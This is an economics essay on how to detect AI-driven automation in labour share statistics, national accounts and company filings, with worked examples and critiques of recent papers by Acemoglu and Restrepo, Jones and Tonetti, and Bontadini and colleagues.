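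These causes also overlap. If an insurer became dominant because it automated first, automation and market power both contributed to the fall. A firm that automates and keeps the savings as profit will look like one that has gained market power. Employers can also use the threat of automation to hold down wages without automating anything. The table is therefore more useful for ruling out wrong explanations than for estimating what percentage of the fall in labour's share each cause explains.

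### Why cheaper machines are a poor explanation

In an influential 2014 account, Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman explained the fall in labour's share by the falling price of capital goods. They argued that as machines got cheaper, firms bought so many more that total spending on them rose relative to wages. This explanation holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1.

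*Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* (Eden and Gaggl, 2019) raises two objections to the claim that cheaper capital reduced labour's share. First, nearly all estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are at or below 1, so cheaper capital should leave labour's share unchanged or raise it. Second, the price of capital as a whole relative to output has stayed roughly constant since the 1970s, because buildings make up so much of the capital stock.

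Eden and Gaggl test how much the account could explain with a favourable elasticity of 1.2. Labour's share in the United States fell by about 4 per cent between 1992 and 2012, from a starting level of 62.3 per cent of income. The model produces about half of that fall when it uses the price of new investment goods, and none of it when it uses the price of the whole capital stock. When it uses the estimated cost of renting capital, which rose, it predicts that labour's share should have increased. A weakness of this last test is that they calculate the rental cost from all income that does not go to labour, so higher profits from market power would also raise it.

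Their objections count against cheaper capital as a cause of the falling labour share, but not against automation in general. In the task model, labour's share falls when machines take over tasks, whatever the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. Because estimates of this elasticity already include some of the automation that cheaper machines encourage, falling machine prices alone probably did not lower labour's share. New capabilities could still have lowered it by letting machines take over tasks they could not do before, as when a language model becomes able to draft contracts.

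Eden and Gaggl conclude that automation contributed to the fall in the labour share, once they separate information and communications technology (ICT) from other capital. They treat ICT equipment as a close substitute for labour, and the cost of using it in the United States fell by about 80 per cent after 1975. In their model, cheaper ICT explains roughly 40 per cent of the fall in the American labour share and over a quarter of the global fall.

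That is a large effect for a type of capital that makes up only about 5 per cent of all American capital, and the supporting evidence is weak. In Eden and Gaggl's comparison of 41 countries, the estimated effect of ICT prices on labour's share is 0.44 with a standard error of 0.43, so the data are compatible with no effect. Computers' share of American income has also fallen since 2000. If computers replaced labour as readily as Eden and Gaggl assume, that share should have risen as computers got cheaper.

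### Counting displacement and new tasks

To estimate automation, Acemoglu and Restrepo start with the economy's total wage bill and remove the effects of productivity growth, shifts between industries, and changes in the cost of labour relative to capital. They attribute the remainder to a change in which tasks people do.

For example, labour's share in an industry might start at 60 per cent, and wages might rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of capital over five years, after adjusting for productivity. With an elasticity of 0.8, labour's share should rise to about 60.5 per cent. If it falls to 55 per cent instead, the method counts the 5.5-point shortfall as displacement. A rise to 63 per cent would count as 2.5 points of reinstatement.

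NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* summarises the results for the United States. Between 1947 and 1987, displacement and reinstatement were about equal, and the wage bill per person grew by 2.5 per cent a year. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement was larger, reinstatement was much smaller, productivity grew more slowly, and the wage bill per person grew by only 1.33 per cent a year. In manufacturing, displacement reduced demand for labour by about 30 per cent. For the whole economy, the World Economic Forum (2020) puts displacement at 16 per cent and reinstatement at 10 per cent for 1987–2016.

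The method infers the loss and gain of tasks from industry totals, without direct observation, and its results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that markets are competitive, so the method would count a 5.5-point rise in insurers' profit margins as displacement. The second is that in any five-year period an industry either automates tasks or creates new ones, but not both. An industry that lost 8 points to automation and regained 3 through new tasks would appear to have lost 5 and gained none. The net change may be right, but the separate totals for displacement and reinstatement are probably too low. This matters for AI, which may automate drafting and create checking work in the same office in the same year.

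Other researchers have looked for direct evidence of automation in task data. Martinez combined data on the tasks in different occupations with industry accounts for 1972–2010, and found that automation could account for more than half of the decline in manufacturing's labour share. Restrepo surveyed the research and concluded that there is wide qualitative support for displacement, though this evidence supports the direction of the effect and doesn't establish its size.

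In Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a study with Keller Scholl of all American jobs from 1999 to 2019. When a job became more automated, its pay and employment did not tend to rise or fall. This is consistent with the task model, which does not predict that automation will reduce pay job by job. Automating half of a job can make the other half more valuable, and gains in some jobs could cancel losses in others. Hanson also concedes that the way people describe automation may have changed over time, which could hide a real increase in automation.

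### How Jones and Tonetti measure past automation

Jones and Tonetti ask how much of American growth came from automation. They start with growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital. It averaged 1.2 per cent a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. They then use four steps to combine this figure with labour's share and an estimate of how many tasks had been automated.

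1. From output per hour and labour's share, they calculate how fast labour became more productive, including any help from automation. The answer is 2.3 per cent a year.
2. They estimate that machines did 33 per cent of tasks in 1950, 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. Machines therefore took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.
3. Automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises output per worker even if nobody gets better at anything. With an elasticity between tasks of 0.3, this adds 1.7 / (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year. Subtracting it from 2.3 leaves −0.1 per cent as the most that people's own improvement and all other sources can have contributed.
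4. Productivity growth equals that −0.1 per cent plus capital's share times the gap between how fast machines and people improve at their tasks. With a capital share of 0.35, the gap must be at least 3.6 percentage points a year.

Almost all growth therefore came from improvements in machines rather than in people, after removing the effect of more education. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's graduates would not be much better than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

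A firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself leaves its costs unchanged and adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. To measure this gain, Jones and Tonetti consider what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. For the software industry, with automation stopped in 1987, the equivalent loss is 50 per cent.

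The task estimates are the weakest part of the calculation, and Jones and Tonetti call them their "heroic measurement". They asked Deep Research, a research tool in ChatGPT, to list 100 or more essential tasks for each sector and then judge what fraction of each was automated in different years. In their published instructions for car manufacturing, they told the model to consider the fraction of farms that have automated a task, apparently a leftover from the version for agriculture.

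The results depend heavily on these estimates and on the elasticity.

| Assumptions | Machines' lead in annual improvement (minimum) | Productivity growth lost by freezing automation in 1950 (minimum) |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity 0.1 | 2.2 points | 57% |
| Elasticity 0.3 | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Elasticity 0.5 | 6.2 points | 134% |
| Elasticity 0.3, automation half as fast | 0.1 points | under 5% |

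A loss above 100 per cent means that productivity would have fallen. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and reported a loss of 134 per cent. The March draft used 0.3, which reduced the loss to 87 per cent. The bottom right figure follows from the others, because the guaranteed loss cannot exceed the machines' lead multiplied by capital's share. If ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true pace, the calculation no longer shows that automation mattered much.

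A second assumption is that firms tend to automate the tasks where human labour is most expensive. Jones and Tonetti defend it with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often good at what people find hard. AI may not follow this pattern. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models AI as taking over several consecutive steps at once, so a firm might automate a cheap step only because it sits between two expensive ones.

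Jones and Tonetti's figures also don't fit well with the idea that faster automation caused the fall in labour's share. Capital's share fell from 35 per cent in 1950 to 33 per cent in 2000, even though the fraction of automated tasks more than doubled. Capital's share then rose to 42 per cent by 2023, although automation was no faster than before. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the fall in labour's share to faster displacement. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it would have to come from slower improvement in machines, slower growth in wages relative to the cost of capital, or something the model leaves out, such as higher profit margins.

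### Why the remaining human tasks slow growth

Jones and Tonetti also use their estimates to project the effects of AI. When tasks are complements, the tasks that people still do hold back output however good the machines become. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a fraction *c* of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1 / (1 − c))^(s / (1 − s))

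where *s* is the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive work. With *s* at 0.3, infinitely productive AI would raise GDP by slightly under a fifth. With *s* at 0.5 the gain would be 50 per cent, and with 0.75 GDP would more than triple.

The calculation leaves out any work that displaced workers go on to do. If former accountants and programmers moved into nursing or construction, they would add to the output of the scarce tasks, and the gain would be larger. The calculated gain is better read as the effect of AI before anyone changes jobs.

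The full projection adds a feedback loop in which automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and research improves machines, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises only from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been with constant growth. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. In slides from May 2026, Jones raises the 2040 growth figure to 13 per cent.

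A simple approximation shows why the scenarios differ so much:

strength of feedback ≈ (people's own improvement + automation rate / (1 − s)) / initial growth of output

Growth explodes if this number is above 1. It is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7) / 3, or about 1, in the first scenario, and about 2 in the second, where the automation rate is 4 per cent. The historical economy is almost exactly at the threshold, so modest errors in the elasticity or in ChatGPT's estimates could completely change the long-run forecast. The forecast for the next few decades is less sensitive. In the first scenario, whether people end up doing 3 per cent of tasks or none makes almost no difference for 75 years, because until then many other human tasks still limit growth.

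Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) disputes the forecast and predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. It argues that AI became general-purpose about a decade ago and that robots will do most physical work as well as a typical person by around 2030. The remaining bottlenecks would then be things like energy, so the elasticity between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, so they can't show whether recent AI has broken the trend.

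This is a fair criticism of the first scenario, which assumes that past trends continue. But the blog's forecast depends on robots, and its main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long computer tasks. As long as people still do the physical tasks, the formula predicts a limited gain from fast progress in cognitive work.

### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Autor and Kausik argue that workers may gain when their share of income falls. An hourly wage equals labour's share times output per hour. If automation cuts labour's share by 1 per cent but raises output per hour by 3 per cent, wages rise by about 2 per cent.

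One study proves that under constant returns to scale, where doubling both labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour worked. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise the average wage. The study then fits a production function to data from the United States and eleven other industrial countries, and finds that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve. For the United States, a 1 per cent fall in labour's share raises wages by an estimated 2.4 per cent. On this estimate, the falling share accounted for about 16 per cent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. In the other countries, labour's share rose slightly from 1995 to 2021, which held wage growth back by an estimated 6 per cent.

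The argument requires competitive markets, as Autor and Kausik acknowledge. If labour's share fell because firms gained market power, output would not have risen to match, and wages would be lower. Their figure of 16 per cent is therefore an estimate of automation's effect on wages, assuming that automation caused the entire fall in labour's share.

There is also a problem with the units. When the elasticity between capital and labour is 1, close to their American estimate of 0.92, the formula for the effect of a 1 per cent fall in labour's share is approximately

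percentage change in wage = labour's share × ln(capital per hour) − 1

With a labour share of 0.6 and capital of $200 per hour worked, the logarithm of capital per hour is 5.3 and wages rise by 2.2 per cent. Entering the same capital as 0.2 thousand dollars makes the logarithm −1.6, and wages fall by 2 per cent. The sign of the wage change should not depend on the unit. It does here because the formula holds a productivity constant fixed while labour's share changes, and the meaning of that constant depends on the units. This does not affect the theorem, but the 16 per cent estimate has no firm basis without a reason to prefer one unit.

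Wages can rise while the labour share falls, so wage growth is not evidence against automation. Even when the average wage rises, workers whose tasks were automated may earn less.

### Singling out cognitive work

Most of this evidence covers automation of every kind, and much of it comes from factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that displacement was fastest in manufacturing, and Restrepo's survey lists manufacturing and retail among the sectors where labour's share fell notably. A fall in the national labour share could come from warehouse robots as easily as from language models.

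Comparing occupations within an industry would help to distinguish automation from rising market power. An insurer's office staff might earn 30 per cent of value added, and its drivers, cleaners and guards 20 per cent. If the insurer gains market power, both shares should shrink in proportion, perhaps to 27 and 18 per cent. If AI takes over claims handling, the office staff's share might drop to 24 per cent while the other stays at 20. The evidence that AI is the cause is stronger if the insurer processes as many claims as before, if its spending on software or AI services has risen without a similar jump in spending on buildings and vehicles, and if the change began only after AI could do the work.

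Offshoring is the hardest alternative to exclude, because it affects the same workers as automation. Jones and Tonetti describe cognitive work as anything a remote worker with a computer could do, and an insurer can send such work to staff in Manila or to software in a data centre. In both cases the office payroll falls, output does not fall, and spending on purchased services rises. To tell the two apart, an analyst needs to know who the supplier is and whether it spends the money on staff or on computing.

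## Finding AI investment in national accounts

National accounts record investment in computers, software and research, so statisticians can look for AI in those figures as well as infer it from missing wages.

The accounts have no separate entry for AI. In *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) note that the American tables of what each industry makes and buys distinguish three types of circular saw blade for woodworking, but have no category that contains only AI products. AI chips share a category with other chips, and AI software with other software. The three economists, who work at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, think that separating them would require commercial data or company filings, because new survey questions would take many years to produce results.

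A large rise in AI investment may add little to measured output because much of the equipment in American data centres is imported, according to Federal Reserve economists quoted by Axios. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP.

### How AI fits into existing categories

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026, preliminary draft) treats AI as a combination of software, data and computing equipment, and looks for it in the existing categories of the national accounts. Whether spending on AI counts as investment depends mostly on how a firm obtains the AI.

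| Spending | Example | Usual treatment in the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | A cloud company equips a data centre | Investment by the cloud company |
| Software, data and research produced in-house | An insurer trains its own claims model | Investment, but with incomplete coverage of data |
| AI services for current production | An insurer pays a model provider for each claim | Purchased input |
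| AI services for building something durable | An insurer rents chips to adapt a model to its own claims | Purchased input, although the adapted model is an investment |
| Reorganisation around AI | An insurer redesigns its claims department | Mostly wages and other running costs |

By one estimate, worldwide sales of AI chips were about $180 billion in 2025, compared with $72 billion for AI software and services, including rented computing. AI investment is therefore most visible at the companies that buy chips, and much less of it appears at the firms that use AI to do their work.

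Bontadini and colleagues propose two indicators of how far AI has spread: AI capital's share of income and the rate at which the rental price of AI capital changes.

### The AI capital income share and the rental price

The AI capital income share is the part of value added that pays for the use of AI capital. A company that owns its chips pays no rent on them, so a statistician has to estimate the rental price, also called the user cost, which is what the company would need to charge for their use.

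Suppose a company borrows $30,000 at 8 per cent a year to buy a chip. It pays $2,400 in interest over the first year. In that time, the price of a new chip with the same performance falls by 20 per cent, to $24,000. A year-old chip is worth a third less than a new one, so the company's chip is now worth $16,000, which is $14,000 less than the company paid. To break even, the company must earn $16,400 from the chip that year, plus enough to cover electricity and other running costs.

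The general formula is:

rental price = asset price × (interest rate + depreciation − expected price gain)

The formula subtracts the expected price gain, which is −20 per cent for the chip, so the fall in price adds to the cost. The result is 30,000 × (0.08 + 0.33 + 0.20), or about $18,400. This is higher than $16,400 because the formula applies both depreciation and the price fall to the full $30,000, a shortcut that is accurate only when the rates are small. The depreciation rate of a third is the one the BEA uses for software. *Toward Economics Statistics On* (Santiago Calderón, 2026) obtains it by dividing 1.65 by a service life of five years. An analyst who instead takes depreciation from the resale prices of used chips should leave out the price term, because resale prices already reflect the fall.

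An office building worth $30,000 that depreciates by 3 per cent a year and rises in price by 2 per cent needs to earn only $2,700 a year. AI capital can therefore account for a much larger share of income than of the capital stock. If a cloud company has value added of $40 million and owns 1,000 AI chips that each earn $16,400 a year, the chips account for $16.4 million of its income, or 41 per cent.

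The rental price formula in the draft by Bontadini and colleagues has the wrong sign on the price term. It subtracts the rate at which AI capital gets cheaper relative to other goods, but the definitions in the draft's footnote imply that it should add this rate. Subtracting it would put the chip's rental price at $6,400, less than half of the value the chip loses in a year. The error affects the level of the rental price but not the speed at which it falls, which Bontadini and colleagues go on to measure.

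### How fast AI is getting cheaper

If the rates in the formula stay constant, the rental price falls as fast as the price of the asset. Bontadini and colleagues can therefore use what customers pay for AI services as a proxy for the cost of AI capital, as long as suppliers' profit margins are stable.

They collect launch prices for 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Providers charge by the token, which is about three-quarters of a word. GPT-4 launched at $45 per million tokens, taking the average of its input and output prices. After excluding two models as unrepresentative and giving less weight to six expensive ones, they find that posted prices fell by 24.5 per cent a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 46 per cent to a rise of 6 per cent, so the data are compatible with no fall.

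Because newer models are also more capable, the four economists divide each price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The adjusted price fell by 38.5 per cent a year, with an interval from 14 to 56 per cent. On his web page *Our AI work*, Jonathan Haskel, one of the four, gives a fall of 30 per cent.

Dividing by the score is hard to justify because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Division treats a model that scores 150 as 1.5 times as capable as a model that scores 100. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the rankings and gaps unchanged, but the first model would then count as only 1.25 times as capable.

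*Measuring the AI Economy* adjusts for quality using the price of reaching a fixed level of performance and estimates of algorithmic progress. It finds that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted output grew by over 2,000 per cent a year. This implies that the quality-adjusted price fell by almost 90 per cent a year. If a firm's AI spending doubles in a year, its real use of AI grows about threefold by the index of Bontadini and colleagues, but about seventeenfold by these figures. Official price indexes use neither method and probably understate the fall in price.

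### Cloud delivery

The most serious measurement error arises when companies rent AI through the cloud. The insurance-claims office that rents its AI system for $150,000 has $650,000 of value added and pays $400,000 in wages. Its accounts show no AI capital income, even though the system replaced staff.

Bontadini and colleagues treat such payments as rent for capital that the user does not own. They add the $150,000 back to the office's capital income and value added. AI capital's share of the office's income rises from zero to 19 per cent and labour's share falls from 62 to 50 per cent, as they would be if the office owned the system. To avoid counting the money twice, they subtract it from the supplier's capital income.

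Adding back the whole payment overcorrects, because some of it isn't income from capital. If $30,000 of a $150,000 payment goes to the supplier's staff and $20,000 to electricity, only $100,000 is left for the owners of the capital, and part of that may be profit from market power.

When the user and the supplier are in the same country, the two errors roughly cancel in the national total, so the country's capital share can look stable while AI spreads from one industry to the next. The errors don't cancel when the supplier is abroad. If a Canadian claims office rents its AI system from an American company, Canada records an import and the United States records the investment in chips. Canadian wages and value added both fall, but Canada's capital accounts don't include the system that replaced the staff.

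Bontadini and colleagues apply the correction to American data for 1987 to 2024. Software's share of income has risen sharply since 2017, but most of the rise was in software-producing industries, which make up only about 6 per cent of the nonfarm business economy. In other industries, the share for software and computing equipment rose only modestly. Adding cloud payments raises that share appreciably, which suggests that digital capital has spread further than official figures show. But the cloud data cover ordinary storage and computing as well as AI, so the correction can't show how much of the additional capital is AI.

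A few companies in the software-producing industries make most of the investment in frontier models, so a national AI capital share may mainly reflect how those companies operate, including what AI laboratories spend on their own compute. Excluding these industries helps, but properly separating those companies from the rest of the economy would require data on individual firms.

A companion paper, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), attributes half of American labour productivity growth between 2017 and 2024 to software products and software research. Growth averaged 2 per cent a year, so software contributed about one percentage point a year. That figure covers all software, not just AI.

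### What cheaper AI does to the income share

Bontadini and colleagues estimate how spending responds to prices, using data on nine industries in twelve countries from 1998 to 2019 and leaving out the information industry. They divide inputs into labour and three kinds of capital: information and communications technology (ICT), other physical capital, and intangibles such as research and organisation. Economists have several measures of substitution between more than two inputs. The paper relies on the Morishima elasticity, which is the percentage change in the ratio between two inputs when one input's price changes by 1 per cent and other prices stay the same. It is below 1 for every pair, so an input that gets cheaper takes a smaller share of costs relative to each of the others. The older Allen elasticity is above 1 for two pairs, neither of which includes labour. The Morishima elasticity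 between labour and ICT is 0.59 when ICT gets cheaper, whereas Eden and Gaggl had treated ICT as a close substitute for labour.

In a simulation where ICT prices fall by 10 per cent a year, labour's share of costs rises and ICT's share reaches zero within 30 years. The shares move in these directions because the elasticities are low. The zero itself is unreliable because it comes from extending a linear equation far beyond the data, in which ICT prices fell by only 0.6 per cent a year.

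The low elasticities may partly result from the cloud error. When computing gets cheaper and firms respond by renting more of it, the extra spending is recorded as purchased inputs, so firms seem to respond less to the price than they actually do. The data also predate current AI systems. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might push the elasticities above 1.

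### How official statistics treat AI and data

The System of National Accounts is the international standard for compiling figures such as GDP. The United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a draft chapter of the standard's 2025 revision, classifies AI systems as a special type of software and encourages countries to report them separately within the software total. A robot or car with built-in AI still counts as equipment.

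The standard partly addresses the cloud problem. If a firm has a long-term contract for a dedicated server and bears the operating risk, the server counts as the firm's own asset. So does a software licence that lasts more than a year, or one that lasts a year and renews automatically. Shorter licences count as purchased inputs, and so does AI billed by usage, which is how many firms buy it. Two insurers using the same software could therefore report different investment if one has a two-year licence and the other pays monthly.

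The new standard also treats data that a firm produces for its own use as an asset if the firm will use them for more than a year. Countries are meant to adopt the changes in 2029–2030. In preparation, Santiago Calderón estimates that American organisations invested $875 billion in such data and databases in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997. According to BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset*, including this investment raises average annual economic growth between 2002 and 2024 by about 0.07 percentage points, and the contribution of IT-related capital to growth by about a third.

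This change will lower labour's measured share even without any automation. Suppose a company has value added of 100 and wages of 60, and spends 3 on producing data for its own use. Counting the 3 as investment raises value added to 103 but leaves wages at 60, so labour's share falls from 60 to 58.3 per cent. Anyone comparing labour's share before and after the change will need a series that applies it to earlier years too.

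The method can also record automation as a fall in data investment. Santiago Calderón multiplies the pay of people who produce data by the estimated fraction of their time spent creating lasting data assets, then scales up the result to cover other costs. The fraction is 90 per cent for data-entry clerks and 40 per cent for data scientists. If a firm replaces its data-entry clerks with an AI system, its measured investment in data falls, even if it now produces more data.

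### Automation, new products or chip profits

If AI behaves like earlier ICT, lower prices alone will reduce AI capital income relative to wages. With an elasticity of 0.59 and constant wages, a 38.5 per cent fall in the rental price of AI leads firms to use about a third more AI per hour of labour, but to spend 18 per cent less on it relative to wages. A rise in AI capital income relative to wages would therefore need a cause other than lower prices.

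A rise in investment is likely due to automation if it occurs in industries that use AI, after counting their cloud payments as investment, and if wages for the affected tasks fall while output does not. If wages stay the same and spending on older software falls instead, AI has replaced that software rather than labor.

When AI is sold as a new product, AI income grows along with new sales. If a million households subscribe to a $20-a-month study assistant, the supplier earns $240 million a year, much of which may be capital income. If the supplier has few employees, labour's share of income across the whole economy falls, even though no firm has automated anything. Some households may have stopped using a human tutor, and that loss would show up in tutors' earnings.

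High profits for chip makers can raise AI capital income even if AI does no additional work. If the chip in the example cost $40,000 instead of $30,000, its owner would have to earn about $21,900 a year from it instead of $16,400. The chip maker's profit would also rise, and that profit counts as capital income in the chip industry. An analyst can detect this by comparing AI capital income with a physical quantity, such as the number of chips in use or tokens processed. If income rises much faster than the quantity, higher prices or profits are a better explanation than automation.

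Idle chips can also inflate the estimate. The rental formula assigns each chip the income its owner needs to earn from it, even if nobody uses it, so a cloud company that builds data centres ahead of demand will appear to have more AI capital income than it earns from customers.

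## Reading automation from company accounts

A national labour share averages over millions of businesses, some of which sell AI to the others. An analyst with a single company's accounts can compare payroll with purchases, profit and the amount of work the company completes. The main measure is again payroll's share of value added. Revenue per employee is easier to calculate because it needs only two published numbers, but it can't distinguish automation from outsourcing.

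### Finding the figures

Few companies report their purchased inputs as one figure, so it is easier to calculate value added by adding up its parts:

value added = payroll + depreciation and amortisation + operating profit

Amortisation is the equivalent of depreciation for software, patents and other intangible assets. Operating profit is profit before interest and income tax. Purchased inputs are revenue minus value added.

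| Figure | Where a listed American company reports it |
|---|---|
| Revenue and operating profit | Income statement |
| Depreciation and amortisation | Cash flow statement |
| Pay in shares and options | Cash flow statement |
| Capitalised software | Notes to the accounts, sometimes the cash flow statement |
| Number of employees | Description of the business in the annual report |
| Payroll | Often nowhere |

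When a company capitalises software, it records part of its engineers' pay as an asset instead of an expense, then charges it to the following years as amortisation. Suppose a company has revenue of 100, purchases of 30, payroll of 50 and no depreciation, which leaves a profit of 20. Its labour share is 50/70, or 71 per cent. If it capitalises 6 of its engineers' pay, its payroll expense drops to 44, profit rises to 26 and the labour share appears to fall to 63 per cent, although the same people are doing the same work. An analyst can reverse this by adding the 6 back to payroll and subtracting it from profit. The correction is approximate, because the capitalised amount can include payments to outside contractors.

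### Missing payroll figures and the new accounting rule

Payroll is the hardest figure to find. *Wage Wars* (Honigsberg and Rajgopal, 2023) reports that barely 15 per cent of American firms disclose their labour costs. Listed companies must state how many people they employ, but according to Law360's *Most Firms Withhold Hard Data In Human Capital Disclosures*, they can largely decide what else to publish about their workforce. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) found that 85 per cent of the S&P 100, an index of large American companies, shortened their workforce disclosures in 2025. Some also gave fewer numbers, often because they had cut their reporting on diversity.

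An analyst can estimate payroll by multiplying headcount by average pay. Listed companies publish the pay of their median employee, though this is usually below the average. Moderate errors in the payroll estimate barely change the level of the labour share, because payroll appears in both the numerator and the denominator. If the analyst estimates payroll at 55 when it is 50, the labour share comes out at 73 per cent instead of 71.

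Estimates of how a company's payroll is changing are vulnerable to error. If the company replaces junior staff with AI, average pay rises because the remaining employees earn more, so an analyst who assumes constant average pay will overstate the fall in payroll. Data vendors such as Revelio Labs estimate pay from public employment records, including online profiles. People may take months to update their profiles after losing a job, so the latest estimates can miss recent layoffs.

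An American accounting rule, ASU 2024-03, should fill much of this gap. The Financial Accounting Standards Board issued it in November 2024. Companies currently group most expenses by function, such as cost of sales or administration. The rule requires them to state how much of each group is employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation and purchases of inventory. These figures will appear in footnotes, as Deloitte's *FASB Issues Final Standard on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses (DISE)* explains, and the income statement will keep its present headings.

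According to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*, the rule applies to annual reports for financial years starting after 15 December 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later. Most companies will therefore publish their first figures, for 2027, in early 2028. They do not have to restate earlier years, so many year-on-year comparisons will not be possible until 2029.

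Starbucks, Boeing, Pfizer and other companies objected that the breakdown would be expensive and more detailed than investors need. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Case for Breaking Out Labor Costs in Disclosure* (2026), a post by four accounting professors, tests whether the information is useful, using Revelio's estimates for about 25,000 company-years between 2009 and 2022. Total wages in selling and administration improved predictions of a company's performance only modestly. Separate wage figures for research, sales and administration helped more, and research wages best predicted long-run revenue growth. The rule does not require companies to separate these functions. This also limits its use for studying automation, because a fall in only administrative pay would help show where machines had taken over tasks.

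The rule has no category for cloud computing or AI services either. These costs stay among the remaining expenses, which companies need only describe in words. Even after 2028, an analyst will often know how much a company pays its own staff but not whether an AI supplier or a contractor does the rest of the work.

### Automation or outsourcing

Suppose the company with revenue of 100 pays all its employees the same. It could cut 20 from its payroll by giving the same work to either an AI service for 8 or a contractor for 18.

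| | At the start | AI service | Contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Purchased inputs | 30 | 38 | 48 |
| Payroll | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Profit | 20 | 32 | 22 |
| Value added | 70 | 62 | 52 |
| Labour share | 71% | 48% | 58% |
| Rise in revenue per employee | – | 67% | 67% |
| Rise in value added per employee | – | 48% | 24% |

Revenue per employee rises by two-thirds in both cases, but only the AI service automates the work. With the contractor, people still do the work, but a different company pays them. The labour share falls further with AI because AI is cheaper in this example. If a contractor in a low-wage country also charged 8, the company's accounts would be the same as with the AI service, so the size of the fall can't be used to distinguish automation from outsourcing.

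Combining the supplier's accounts with the company's can settle the question. Suppose neither supplier buys anything from other firms, so the company and its supplier have a combined value added of 70 with either supplier. If the contractor spends 15 of its 18 on wages, the combined labour share is 45/70, or 64 per cent. If the AI supplier spends 2 of its 8 on wages, the combined share is 46 per cent. Few suppliers publish enough for this calculation, but rough information still helps. For example, if a contractor hired about as many people as the company let go, people are probably still doing the work.

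A company can also move work to its own offices abroad. If new employees there do the same work for 8, the company's payroll is 38 and its labour share falls to 54 per cent, but its headcount and revenue per employee stay the same. A breakdown of staff by country would show the move.

Payroll figures miss automation that affects only the work a company buys from outside. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, to examine whether firms replaced freelancers with AI. Between the last quarter of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the businesses that had used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent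 nothing on them three years later.

Among firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar drop in spending on freelance marketplaces came with only 3 cents more spending on AI. For the next group, the figure was 30 cents. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of the price of automated work. Stevens, who works for Ramp, ranked firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter, and firms with unusually high spending in one quarter tend to spend less later, with or without AI. He also notes that the most exposed firms had significantly higher freelance spending at the end of 2021, before ChatGPT, which suggests that their spending was already falling.

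If the company in the example replaced freelance work costing 10 with AI services costing 1, its payroll and revenue per employee would not change. But its labour share would fall from 71 to 63 per cent, because the saving of 9 would become profit.

AI can also lead a company to bring work in-house. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June, found that 32 per cent worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product because they could build it with AI coding agents. If the example company cancels a subscription that costs 6 and spends 1 on AI to build a replacement, its value added rises to 75 and its labour share falls to 67 per cent, even though none of its own staff have lost a task and any lost work was at the software supplier.

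### Other reasons the figures change

Technology companies pay many of their employees partly in shares, and often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out this cost. If a company pays 40 in cash wages and 10 in shares, and reports an adjusted profit of 30, an analyst who uses only cash wages and adjusted profit will calculate a labour share of 40/70, or 57 per cent. Adding the stock pay, which is listed in the cash flow statement, to wages and subtracting it from adjusted profit raises the labour share to 50/70, or 71 per cent.

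Acquisitions change the mix of businesses inside a company. Suppose the company buys a software firm with revenue of 40, purchases of 10, payroll of 10 and profit of 20. The merged company's labour share is 60 per cent, and if pay per person is the same at both firms, its revenue per employee is 17 per cent higher than the buyer's was before. To check whether an acquisition explains such changes, an analyst can add the two firms' figures together for the year before the deal. In this example, their combined labour share would already have been 60 per cent. A firm bought in December also distorts revenue per employee, because it adds its whole staff to the year-end headcount but only a few weeks of revenue.

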